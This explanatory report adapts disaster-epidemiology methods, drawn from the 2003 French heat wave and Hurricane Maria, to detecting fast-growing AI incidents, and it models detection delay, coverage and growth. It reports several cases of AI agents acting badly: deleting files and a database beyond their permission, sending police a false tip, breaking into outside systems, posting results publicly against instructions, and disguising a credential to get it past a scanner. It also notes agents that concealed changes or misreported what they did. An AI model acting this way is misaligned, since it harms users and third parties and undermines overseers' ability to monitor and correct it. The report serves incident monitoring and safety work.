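# Detecting and assessing a fast-moving AI incident when routine monitoring is too slow

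## What counts as a fast AI incident, and how word of it travels

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. Organisations that run AI systems look for incidents in their routine telemetry, which consists of the logs, dashboards and reports they collect and review in normal operation. Regulators depend largely on company reports, and public databases add cases even later, from the news. These arrangements work tolerably well for an incident that changes little over a few days, but badly for one that grows a hundredfold in that time.

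A fast AI incident is one that grows enough between two routine checks of the data that it would change what the person in charge does. The growth may be in the number of machines, accounts or people affected, or in the damage to a single one. Whether an incident is fast depends as much on how the team monitors as on the incident itself. A team that reads its alerts every morning faces a fast incident if ten hijacked accounts become a thousand overnight, while a team whose software checks every action as it happens might stop the same incident at the second account. A single wrongful act that doesn't grow is not a fast incident, even if it is serious or goes undiscovered for months.

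The fastest incidents involve agents, which are AI models that use tools to run code, browse or send messages, among other things, with little step-by-step human direction. They can do damage before a human reviewer has time to double-check their actions. In September 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a link between folders led the agent to misjudge where the test copy ended. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April of that year.

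People who misuse a model at scale are slower, but they spread the harm across many victims. Suppose a fraud ring uses cloned voices to imitate relatives in distress and places several thousand calls in a weekend. Each victim knows about one call, and each bank sees a few odd transfers. The company that serves the voice model could see the volume unless the ring has split its work among many accounts.

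A faulty model update reaches all its users through the release itself. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. If OpenAI had released it, every agent built on the model would have had both faults from the first day. Companies sometimes catch problems only after launch. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes AI features that large technology companies withdrew within days.

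### From event to decision

Word of an incident passes through seven steps: event, trace, collection, alert, triage, recognition and decision. These steps are a shortened version of a public health timeline that Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues laid out for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. Their timeline runs from a person's exposure to a disease to the health department's intervention. Dating each milestone shows where the delays occurred. A false police tip from the summer of 2026 is a useful example because most of its dates are public, although it never grew and so was not a fast incident.

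**Event.** At about 11:30 pm on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the Philadelphia police's online tip form for a real unsolved homicide with an invented eyewitness account, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for itself on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade purchases, logins and destructive submissions but did not rule out sending forms. At this stage, there may be no one who knows about the incident, and delay begins if the harm is invisible at first or no single action looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that took a series of steps that were each acceptable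 but led towards an outcome nobody would have approved.

**Trace.** The police had a record of the tip, and Anthropic had another in the transcript, the record of an agent's reasoning, messages and actions in one run. Traces are usually spread across several parties like this. A developer holds the transcripts of its own tests, a customer holds the files and accounts on which an agent worked, a cloud provider holds network and storage records, and a victim holds whatever arrived. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that none of these parties can see all the possible signs of harm alone. Finding out who has what takes time, and a trace that nobody kept can't be recovered. Cross reports that Claude deleted the lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor, in November 2026, and that he recovered them only because the storage service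 Dropbox had kept older versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

**Collection** means bringing the trace to a person or program that will examine it. In Philadelphia, the notification email went to the spam folder, and word of the event got no further on the police side. Elsewhere, delays usually occur because data move in batches. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, as IT Brief UK described it in March 2026, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. That is quick for a ten-minute session, but if an agent goes wrong in the first hour of a two-day session, the review comes about two days later. Privacy rules slow collection further when the trace belongs to a customer and the analyst works for the developer.

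An **alert** comes from a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts text or actions into categories) that flags something as suspicious. The delay depends on how often the program runs and how strict its threshold is. Developers tend to combine quick filters on each input and output, slower classifiers on whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of the accumulated logs. The quickest arrangement checks an action before it takes effect. One classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blocks an attempted escape from a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But a classifier built for escapes doesn't help with an unforeseen act such as a polite message in a web form. In a study of generative-AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.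 Those were production incidents in commercial services, so monitors may catch a smaller share of stranger behaviour.

**Triage** is the first sorting of alerts into those to act on, those to investigate and those to close. The developer or the customer's security team normally does it, and the delay comes from alerts waiting in a queue. Agents produce a lot of text. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Semafor, the three outside investigators spent six days on site and had roughly 1,300 transcripts to deal with, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

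**Recognition** happens when someone able to act understands that the alerts amount to an incident. Often another organisation holds the information they need to do so. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026 because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A reviewer who believed this would have read the transcripts as a normal exercise.

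Disagreement about what counts as an incident adds to the delay. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near misses. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, and California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) also covers certain cases of a model deceiving its developer before any harm follows. A police tip that went to spam would qualify for the database but probably not under either law. Regulators are the last to know in any case, since their information usually starts with a company that has already recognised the problem and judged it reportable. A company may also understand only part of an incident for a long time. Two months after disclosing the July intrusion, OpenAI was still working out how far its agents' activity had reached, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026).

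**Decision.** Somebody pauses the model, withdraws the update, cuts off access or warns the people affected. The main causes of delay are doubt about who has the authority to act and the disruption of stopping a useful service on evidence that may be wrong. Victims may know the most about the harm, but they can rarely stop anything beyond their own accounts.

Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip in its own test logs on 28 September and published the case on 9 October. The detection delay, the time from the start of an incident to the moment someone able to act recognises it, was 72 days, and publication took another 11. Public health measures such intervals separately. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Implementation Toolkit* sets a target of seven days to detect a suspected threat, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the early response. By that standard, Anthropic's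 problem was overwhelmingly slow detection. For an agent that deletes hundreds of files a second, targets in days are useless and would have to be set in seconds or minutes.

### How good is a detector?

Detection delay is one of four basic measures, and the other three come from counting. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions in a day and 50 go wrong. Its monitor covers 8,000 of the sessions but not the other 2,000, which run on customers' own machines.

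| Sessions in one day | Went wrong | Ran normally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the monitor, flagged | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Visible to the monitor, not flagged | 10 | 7,690 | 7,700 |
| Not visible to the monitor | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of affected systems or people that a source of information includes, here 40 of the 50 bad sessions, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. A vendor might report the same product's sensitivity as 75% by counting only the 40 bad sessions it covers, so it is worth asking which denominator the vendor used. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 30 of 300, or 10%.

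Positive predictive value falls as incidents become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. With five bad sessions a day instead of 50, this monitor would raise about three real alarms among some 270 false ones, and its predictive value would drop to about 1%. Buehler and colleagues accepted that the predictive value of a bioterrorism alarm stays near zero while attacks remain extremely unlikely. Serious AI incidents are also rare. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would have mixed those four in with some 480 false alarms.

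False alarms matter because people have to read them. Suppose the company in the table has three reviewers with a combined 18 hours a day for alerts, and a careful reading takes 20 minutes. They can read 54 of the day's 300 alerts. After a week, more than 1,700 are waiting, about a month's work, and the detection delay grows with the queue. The reviewers could get through all 300 each day by spending under four minutes on each, but they would misjudge more of them. They could raise the threshold until only 54 alerts a day come through, but they would then miss some of the 30 real ones, probably including the faint early ones. Or they could monitor fewer sessions, which would reduce coverage. With staff and hours fixed, improving speed, coverage or accuracy means sacrificing some of the other two.

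The constraint is looser if the system can change. Buehler and colleagues point out that a new type of data or a better algorithm can raise sensitivity without lowering predictive value. AI models can also do much of the reading when there are too many transcripts to search by hand, as with 481 million, which moves part of the shortage from staff to computing. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. It recommends putting the strongest real-time checks where the stakes are high, where an agent has wide access to tools and memory, and where nobody can undo the action, as with a money transfer or a deleted record. That seems right for fast incidents, since even a correct alert about an irreversible act is of little use an hour later.

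### What disaster epidemiology offers, and where the comparison is weak

Health departments have long worked under the same shortage. Disaster epidemiology is the branch of public health that assesses the short- and long-term health effects of disasters, in large part to give decision-makers information while they can still prevent deaths and injuries. According to CDC's *About Disaster Epidemiology*, most death data, including vital statistics, come too late and with too little detail to guide a response, and a disaster can overwhelm the medical examiners who supply them. Health departments therefore look for deaths and injuries themselves, in hospitals, shelters and pharmacies, and run rapid household surveys using a standard method called CASPER. They want a situational assessment, which is a quick estimate of what is happening, how large it is, who is affected and whether it is growing.

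The case for borrowing these methods is that the data have similar problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that with AI systems, as with pathogens, the size of the exposed population is unknown, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is incomplete and uneven. AI systems themselves are much less like pathogens.

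Unlike patients, who differ in age, health and habits, a thousand instances of one model share every weakness, so an investigator who understands one transcript well can often explain many others. Shared weaknesses also affect detection. When identical agents do identical things, a monitor that misses one tends to miss the rest. The monitor in the table misses four bad sessions in ten, so in the worst case it has a 40% chance of missing five in a row. If its misses were independent, that chance would be only about 1% (0.4⁵), and even a mediocre monitor would soon catch an incident with many cases.

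Agents also leave far better records than patients do, and developers can replay them. OpenAI replayed sessions in which a model had misbehaved to see whether new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. Developers can also stop their agents centrally, which is impossible with a virus. OpenAI did so when it paused all internal use of that model. Developers lose both advantages when people download a model and run it on their own computers. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The same OpenAI model was told to post a result only to the company's internal Slack, but it also posted the result on a public site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already seen the method and later used it in their own work.

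Finally, some agents may try to hide what they did. Anthropic has collected test cases in which agents altered records, concealed a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The evidence from real incidents is more mixed. In the 2026 cases where its models attacked outside systems, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents. One of OpenAI's agents disguised a credential to get it past an automated scanner, but plainly told its user that it was doing so. People who misuse models are likely to hide what they did. Disease surveillance has little experience with this, because even a deliberately released pathogen does not change its behaviour in response to the clinic counting cases. Investigators of an AI incident have to ask who could have edited each record, and give more weight to logs that the agent could not access.

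## How disaster epidemiology gives up accuracy and coverage for speed

Health departments usually have several ways to count the victims of a disaster, and the quick ones miss more people than the slow ones. After the August 2003 heat wave in France and Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, officials published early death tolls that were far too low, and researchers later produced much better ones. Of the two early tolls, only the French one was useful despite its inaccuracy.

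### France, August 2003

Between 1 and 5 August 2003, the average daily maximum temperature in France rose from about 25°C to 37°C, and it stayed near that level for more than a week. *Excess mortality related to the August 2003 heat wave in France* (Fouillet, Rey and colleagues, 2006) later compared each day's deaths with the number expected from the death rates of the previous three years. Epidemiologists call the difference excess deaths. Deaths first rose above their normal range on 4 August. The daily excess reached 1,193 on 8 August and 2,200 on 12 August, and deaths were back to normal by 19 August.

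Nobody had these figures at the time. Lagadec's *Understanding the French 2003 Heat Wave Experience* describes what officials knew and did each day. On 5 August the health ministry heard of two or three cases, all from Brittany, a region that largely escaped the heat. Around 6 August, emergency calls and hospital emergency work began to rise. An epidemiologist in the health minister's office asked that day for a public notice, which took the ministry two days to write. The weather service, Météo France, published its own warning on 7 August, with sound advice for elderly people but without the health ministry's involvement.

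Friday 8 August was probably the best chance to recognise the disaster. Patrick Pelloux, who led the emergency physicians' union, tried to warn the authorities that emergency rooms could not cope. His warning reached the directorate for hospitals when it should have gone to the directorate for health. The two were in the same building but had no real links. The minister's staff dismissed the cases he reported as "natural deaths". The Institut de veille sanitaire, the national health surveillance institute, decided to run a scientific survey but put it off until Monday because nobody there thought one could start on a Friday afternoon. Going by the later daily figures, the heat killed at least 2,400 people that weekend.

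Pelloux spent the weekend warning the press of a looming disaster and spoke of some 50 deaths. Officials took him for an activist with a grievance about hospital budgets. The true number was already in the thousands, but no emergency physician could have known that, since more than half of the excess deaths happened at home or in retirement homes. A few people with authority over their own services acted without waiting for a national count. Pierre Carli, the head of the Paris emergency medical service, searched the web on Friday evening and had a treatment protocol ready by the next morning. The Paris hospital administration told each of its hospitals to take all necessary measures.

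On Monday 11 August the heat wave was on the front pages, and the health minister gave a reassuring television interview from his holiday house. Deaths peaked the next day. On 14 August the prime minister ordered a general mobilisation of hospitals, and the heat broke the same day. (The Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *France caught cold by heatwave* (2003) dates the emergency response to a day earlier.) There were 5,131 excess deaths from 12 to 14 August, over a third of the total.

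France registers every death, but its death statistics could not have raised the alarm. Inserm, the national medical research institute, compiled doctors' death certificates and published the results once a year. Classifying the causes took even longer. When Fouillet and colleagues did their analysis, Inserm was still checking the causes of death for 2002 and had to rush those for August 2003. Lagadec adds that the reporting form had no category for heat. Even an instant count of certified heat deaths would have been badly incomplete, because doctors attributed only 3,306 deaths directly to heatstroke, overheating or dehydration. Most of the other victims were recorded under heart disease, lung disease and other ordinary causes.

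The same error can occur with AI incidents. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to send money, the bank records a transfer. Investigators who count only the cases already labelled as AI fraud will miss most cases until the rest are labelled.

### Three counts of the same deaths

The Institut de veille sanitaire based its first national estimate of deaths from France's 2003 heat wave on figures from a funeral company. Its report *Impact sanitaire de la vague de chaleur en France* (2003) explains that Paris hospitals presented their deaths at a meeting on 13 August, and that the institute also obtained figures from Pompes Funèbres Générales, which handled about a quarter of French funerals, with uneven coverage across the country. The institute adjusted for the worse situation in Paris and other cities and for the delay between a death and a funeral, and estimated 3,000 deaths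 in the first week of the epidemic. Within days it considered 5,000 plausible.

Its preliminary analysis at the end of August gave 11,435 deaths for the first half of the month. On 20 August, the health minister had asked Inserm to establish the exact scale of the disaster within a month (Inserm, 2003). That study put the toll at about 14,800 for the first 20 days of August, 60% more deaths than normal, according to Santé publique France's *The August 2003 heat wave*. Fouillet and colleagues, who had worked on the study, later gave a final figure of 14,729, 55% more than normal.

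The first figure was about a fifth of the final one, partly because it covered only one week. But it was 60 times the number newspapers were reporting at the time, and it ended the argument over whether anything unusual was happening. The government mainly recalled hospital staff from holiday and reopened wards that had closed for August. Those measures make as much sense for 3,000 deaths as for 15,000, so a more accurate number would not have changed the decision. The estimate could not show which towns needed help most or how high the final toll would be.

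During the 2003 heatwave, the French health minister used a week's count based on a quarter of the funerals as an estimate of total deaths. AFP's *French government confirms up to 3,000 deaths from heatwave* (2003) reports that on 17 August he gave a range of 1,600 to 3,000 and said the final figures would certainly be in the upper part of it. More than 11,000 people had already died. He should have presented the count as a minimum, because it left out most funerals and burials lag behind deaths.

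The estimate's main weakness was that it arrived the day after deaths had peaked, although it required only existing methods and a request to a company that already had the data. Funeral figures would have shown less of the surge on 8 August, because burials lag behind deaths. Fire brigades and ambulance services were seeing the surge by then, but the health authorities had no arrangement for collecting that information.

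### What France built afterwards

In July 2004 the surveillance institute began automatically collecting daily data from hospital emergency departments, an emergency doctors' service and town registry offices. This method, called syndromic surveillance, uses symptoms and provisional diagnoses that staff already record, rather than confirmed causes. Each of these sources can supply a sentinel signal, which is an observation from a few places or measures chosen because they tend to change early in an incident.

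Choosing what to measure is hard. *How emergency departments might alert for prehospital heat-related excess mortality?* (Claessens, Taupin and colleagues, 2006) examined the records of two Paris emergency departments. Between 3 and 19 August 2003 they saw 3,851 patients, against 3,580 in the same days of 2002 and 3,297 in 2001. The increase in the year of the disaster was no bigger than the one the year before, so a manager watching the number of visits would have noticed nothing unusual. The kind of patient did change, however. The researchers tried 2,047 combinations of routine measurements on one hospital's records and chose an index that multiplies three percentages: patients over 70, patients with a temperature above 39°C, and patients who were admitted or died in the department. The index closely followed daily deaths in Paris, even though only 18 heat patients had died in the two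 departments.

The index also produced no false alarms in three summers, but that result means little because Claessens and colleagues chose an alarm threshold that made false alarms impossible in those summers. They set it at the highest value the index had reached outside the heat wave. They also checked the index on the second hospital's patients, which is better evidence, though it comes from the same city and the same heat wave.

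A new heat wave in July 2006 gave the national system a fairer test. In *Assessment of a Syndromic Surveillance System Based on Morbidity Data*, Josseran, Fouillet and colleagues (2010) examined 15 emergency departments in and around Paris over 92 days, 13 of which were hot enough for an official heat alert. Epidemiologists published each day's bulletin within 15 hours of midnight, 1,373 of the 1,380 expected data sets arrived, and the system cost only about €287 a day. But more than a third of the visits had no usable diagnosis, mostly because four departments hardly recorded any.

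Detection depended on what the epidemiologists counted. The total number of visits was abnormally high on only one of the 13 alert days, a sensitivity of 8%. Diagnoses of malaise were high on 11 of the alert days (85%), but also on 21 ordinary days, so about a third of the alarms were real. Some combinations of three or four diagnoses detected 12 of the 13 alert days. The highest share of real alarms for any measure was 56%, for a combination of dehydration and low blood sodium.

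Josseran and colleagues judged the system against the temperature rather than against illness or deaths, so some of the "false" alarms may have reflected people who really did fall ill on days just below the official threshold. A system that only recognises hot days adds little to a thermometer. It is more useful for showing whether people are suffering on those days, and for detecting events that no instrument measures directly. Most AI incidents are of this second kind. A company that watches only its total traffic is like the manager counting visits, and might do better to watch the mix of requests.

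Faster detection has not clearly saved lives either. France also built a heat plan around weather warnings. *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities* (Pascal, Le Tertre and Saoudi, 2012) found 411 extra deaths in those cities in 2006. The excess risk of death was 3.3% lower on days when the plan was active (95% confidence interval from 10.3% lower to 4.4% higher), so the plan may have helped modestly or not at all.

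### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and knocked out power, water, telephones and roads. In early December the official death toll was 64, but later estimates were in the thousands.

| Deaths | Published | Method | Period covered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | December 2017 | Deaths officially attributed to the storm | From landfall to early December 2017 | None given |
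| 4,645 | 29 May 2018 | Interviews with 3,299 households | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 793 to 8,498 |
| 2,975 | 28 August 2018 | Registered deaths minus the number a model predicted | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

The official count of deaths from Hurricane María was both slow and too low. The Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every storm death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner out over damaged roads. The Milken Institute School of Public Health's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* attributes the low figure mainly to the rules for linking a death to the storm, which in practice admitted only direct deaths, such as drownings and injuries from flying debris. A patient whose breathing equipment stopped when the power failed would probably not have counted. Few doctors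 were trained to certify disaster deaths, and some worried about legal liability if they named the hurricane. Registry staff noticed that deaths were well above the usual 75 or so a day, but when they checked the certificates, hardly any mentioned the storm.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) estimated deaths from a household survey instead of death certificates. Between 17 January and 24 February 2018, interviewers visited randomly chosen households across the island and asked who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. Of the 9,522 household members, 38 had died between the storm and the end of 2017, an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people. The researchers subtracted the official rate for the same months of 2016 and scaled the difference up to the whole population.

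The interval is so wide because the survey recorded only 38 deaths. Each one represented more than 300 deaths on the island, so a few more or fewer by chance would have changed the total by about a thousand. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in their households to interview. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval from 1,506 to 9,889.

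The Milken researchers used the death register to produce the estimate of 2,975 deaths. Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports that this became the official toll. The researchers fitted a statistical model to deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 and used it to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane. They also adjusted for emigration, which had cut the population by about 8% by February. The model predicted 13,633 deaths over six months, and the register contained 16,608. For September to December, the excess was 2,098, which is less than half of the survey's central estimate for nearly the same period but well inside the survey's interval.

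The survey was therefore a poor guide to how many people had died, but it was good evidence that the official count of 64 was too low, because even the bottom of the survey's interval was 12 times as high. Quoting 4,645 without the interval left out the most important part of the result. The official count had no interval and was much further from the truth than the survey's estimate.

Speed alone doesn't explain these errors. By December 2017 the *New York Times* had published an estimate of 1,052 excess deaths for September and October, and two academics, Santos-Lozada and Howard, had published one of 1,218. The Milken estimate for the same two months, published nine months later, was 1,271. The early estimates came out at about the same time as the count of 64 but were far closer, because they were made by comparing total deaths with a normal year, without first determining causes. Early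 totals still tend to be too low, because after the storm the average death took 17 days to reach the register instead of 12. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a review of all the estimates that puts the toll by early spring 2018 somewhat higher still, between 3,000 and 3,500.

A household survey is slow and imprecise, and the register has better data, but a survey doesn't need the cooperation of whoever holds the records. The Puerto Rican government stopped sharing its mortality data in December 2017 and refused a request from Kishore and colleagues. Outsiders who want to know the size of an AI incident may well be in the same position, because the developer would hold the logs.

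### The methods in order of speed

Undertakers, emergency rooms, household interviews and death registers are some of the sources that epidemiologists use at different times after a disaster begins. *Public health information in crisis-affected populations* (Checchi, Warsame and colleagues, 2017) is the most useful survey of these and other methods, and reviews what is known about each in wars and natural disasters. The ratings below are based on that review and on the French and Puerto Rican cases.

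| Method | Speed | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key informants | Hours to days | Patchy | Good for unmistakable events, poor for the rest |
| Sentinel sites | Days, if already running | Low, only the chosen places | Good for trends, weak for totals |
| Active case finding | Days to weeks | High in the area searched | Depends on how distinctive a case is |
| Sample survey | One to several months | Whole population, by inference | Fair on average, with a wide margin |
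| Full registration | Months to over a year | Nearly complete where the system works | Best for totals, unreliable for causes |

**Key informants** are people likely to hear of trouble early, such as village leaders, nurses or, in Paris, emergency physicians. In trials in four places, they identified 55% to 73% of the deaths in the previous 60 days. They also raise many false alarms. *People-centred surveillance* (Ratnayake, Tammaro and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in Côte d'Ivoire that produced 3,734 reports of possible disease. Nurses judged 420 of these to be plausible cases, and laboratories confirmed 23. Half of the reports were of cholera, and none of those was confirmed. In a similar network in Liberia, 82% of the reported maternal deaths were real, but only 8% of the suspected haemorrhagic fevers were, probably because neighbours can recognise a death in childbirth but cannot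 diagnose a fever.

**Sentinel sites** report regularly from a few places, in the hope that these resemble the rest. In a rural part of the Central African Republic with 158,000 inhabitants, health workers in 24 randomly chosen villages asked about deaths every week and, after rigorous training, found over 90% of them. Such sites quickly show whether deaths are rising, but estimating the total number of deaths requires knowing how many people live in the area, which is difficult when many are fleeing. The sites also need to exist before the emergency to provide data quickly. In refugee camps in eastern Chad, a comparable system took two to five months to set up, and by then the emergency phase was over.

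**Active case finding** means looking for cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. During a measles epidemic in Katanga, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, volunteers who asked community leaders about deaths found 376 from measles, while health facilities had reported 27. The method is labour-intensive, and a system of this kind in the refugee settlements of Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, needed 354 staff. At least 74% of its alerts for measles and watery diarrhoea were correct, but only about half or fewer of those for meningitis and diphtheria were. Searchers also have to know what they are looking for, so the method works well only after somebody has recognised the incident.

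**Sample surveys** like the one in Puerto Rico give the first figure for a whole population with a measured margin of error. But Checchi and colleagues say that field teams often carry them out badly, that nobody has validated the standard questionnaires on deaths, and that the results are weeks or months out of date. **Full registration** is the standard by which epidemiologists judge every other method, but many countries register only a small share of deaths even in peacetime.

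With AI agents, the full record can come before the first partial reports. A developer's logs are a kind of full registration, and the developer can search them within minutes instead of months, at least for agents on its own servers. When harm happens elsewhere, to people the developer can't see, the first report will still probably come from someone who encounters the harm directly, as an emergency physician does in a disaster.

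Humanitarian agencies try to combine the benefits of several methods in early warning, alert and response systems, which the World Health Organization leads in emergencies. Clinics report a short list of syndromes, such as bloody diarrhoea, and a count above a set threshold triggers an investigation. Some thresholds are based on statistics, while others are arbitrary. Checchi and colleagues argue that these systems have relied too much on weekly tables and too little on telephone calls. In Pakistan's system, immediate alerts accounted for 90% of the outbreaks detected. Checchi and colleagues suggest that a new system should start within two weeks and may begin with alerts alone, adding routine counts only after two months.

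In Checchi and colleagues' full timetable for a new crisis, a list of which organisations are working where should be ready within 24 hours. Within 48 hours, agencies should publish a first analysis based on what they already knew about the population, its diseases and its clinics. A fuller analysis with findings from the field should follow within 14 days, and a survey of death rates, malnutrition and vaccination within two months. The 48-hour analysis contains almost no new data, so its quality depends on work done before the crisis. Checchi and colleagues don't want aid to wait for the later steps, because experience from earlier emergencies is usually enough to choose the first measures.

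### How often the information arrives in time

In practice, agencies fall far short of this timetable. Checchi and colleagues looked for the minimum set of information in the first six months of 20 large crises that began between 2010 and 2015, 13 of them armed conflicts and seven natural disasters. None had the full set. Early warning systems were most often on time, in ten of the 20 crises. Aid agencies produced a rapid joint assessment on time in seven, timely death rates were available in three, and a working map of available health services existed in none. Counting late information roughly doubled these numbers, so about half of the information agencies produced came too late.

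The true record may be a little better, because this was a desk search and some reports circulate only among agencies on the ground. But a report that trained epidemiologists could not find afterwards was probably little use to a newcomer during the emergency either. Outbreak surveillance is slow even where it exists. Ratnayake and colleagues cite a review of outbreaks in fragile states in which the median time from the first patient's symptoms to detection was 29 days, and the longest was 80.

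Checchi and colleagues give several reasons. Wars and disasters tend to strike countries whose health statistics were already weak, and then weaken those statistics further. Fighting keeps data collectors out, and some combatants don't want the data collected. Few relief workers can design a sound sample, and those who can are rarely available in the first weeks. Donors have neglected research into better methods, so field manuals recommend some untested ones. No permanent organisation is responsible for the work. A tracking service inside the World Health Organization lasted only from 2008 to 2010. Checchi and colleagues want a standing, independent service with its own money and staff in the countries most at risk.

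The best evidence for that proposal comes from Somalia, where a food security and nutrition unit had worked since the famine of the 1990s. In the crisis of 2011, the unit collected data on deaths and malnutrition in the south and centre of the country despite the fighting, but the humanitarian response was still late.

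## How growth and reporting delay set the size of an incident at detection

A day's delay in reporting adds a day of damage if an incident stays the same size, but makes the incident 16 times as large if it doubles every six hours. The value of early detection therefore depends on how an incident spreads, and AI incidents spread in four main ways.

### Four ways of spreading

Agents can pass a behaviour to each other in messages or in files that others read later. For example, one agent may find a forbidden shortcut or read an attacker's instructions, and the agents that copy its behaviour pass it on in turn. If each affected agent affects more than one other on average, the number of affected agents grows exponentially at first.

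A worm, which is software that copies itself, spreads exponentially for the same reason. Each infected machine searches for others with the same flaw and copies the program onto them, so the worm can spread without persuading anyone.

People also copy misuse methods that work. For example, someone might find a way to make a model write convincing fraud scripts and show a few associates, who show others. This growth can be exponential too, but probably over days or weeks, since people have to hear of the method and try it. A public post can make use of the method jump suddenly, because many people learn it at once.

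When a problem comes from a shared model or update, the number of affected systems jumps suddenly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that one compromised part of the AI supply chain, such as model weights or an update channel, can expose many otherwise independent organisations. A shared environment can do the same. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson describes how something on a popular website or in a company's common code could make every agent that reads it misbehave. Investigators could easily mistake this for contagion, because many agents go wrong within a short time even though none has influenced another.

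Early detection helps less when a fault reaches many agents at once than when it spreads gradually. Suppose a company sends a faulty update to 50,000 agents at nine in the morning. Recognising the fault at ten instead of noon can shorten the harm, but all 50,000 agents already have it. A staged release would help more. If the company first updates 500 agents, and each faulty agent has a 1% chance of prompting a report, there is a 99% chance of at least one report. If the company waits long enough for that report to arrive and then stops the release, the other 49,500 agents never get the fault.

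### The size at recognition

For an incident that grows exponentially, a short calculation gives its approximate size when someone able to act recognises it. If each case has the same probability *p* of leading to a report, the first reported case is, on average, number 1/*p*. If one case in a hundred leads to a report, about a hundred cases will have occurred by then. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many people are already infected when the first death in an outbreak occurs.

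The report still has to reach someone who can act. Call this reporting delay *d*, and call the doubling time, in which the number of affected systems or people doubles, *T*. During the delay the number of cases doubles *d*/*T* times, so

size at recognition ≈ (1/*p*) × 2^(*d*/*T*)

With *p* = 1%, *d* = 24 hours and *T* = 6 hours, the incident doubles four times during the delay, growing from 100 cases to 1,600. Fifteen of every 16 cases happen after the reported one. Growing from one case to 100 takes about 40 hours, so detection comes about 64 hours after the first case.

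| Situation | Share of cases reported | Reporting delay | Doubling time | Size at recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 24 hours | 6 hours | 1,600 |
| Ten times the coverage | 10% | 24 hours | 6 hours | 160 |
| Delay shorter by 20 hours | 1% | 4 hours | 6 hours | About 160 |
| Growth twice as fast | 1% | 24 hours | 3 hours | 25,600 |
| Growth half as fast | 1% | 24 hours | 12 hours | 400 |

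If an incident doubles every six hours, raising coverage tenfold reduces its size at detection about as much as cutting the delay by 20 hours, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. This assumes the added sources report their cases as reliably as the old ones. The equivalent cut in delay depends on how fast the incident grows. For a fraud method that doubles every week, it is 23 days, so recruiting more banks to report may help more than shortening the delay. For something that doubles every ten minutes, it is only 33 minutes, and a team that takes a day to read its reports will be far too late with either level of coverage. A source that already sees 20% of cases can increase its coverage only fivefold.

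Doubling time has the largest effect in the table, and it is the only quantity the defender doesn't choose and usually doesn't know at first.

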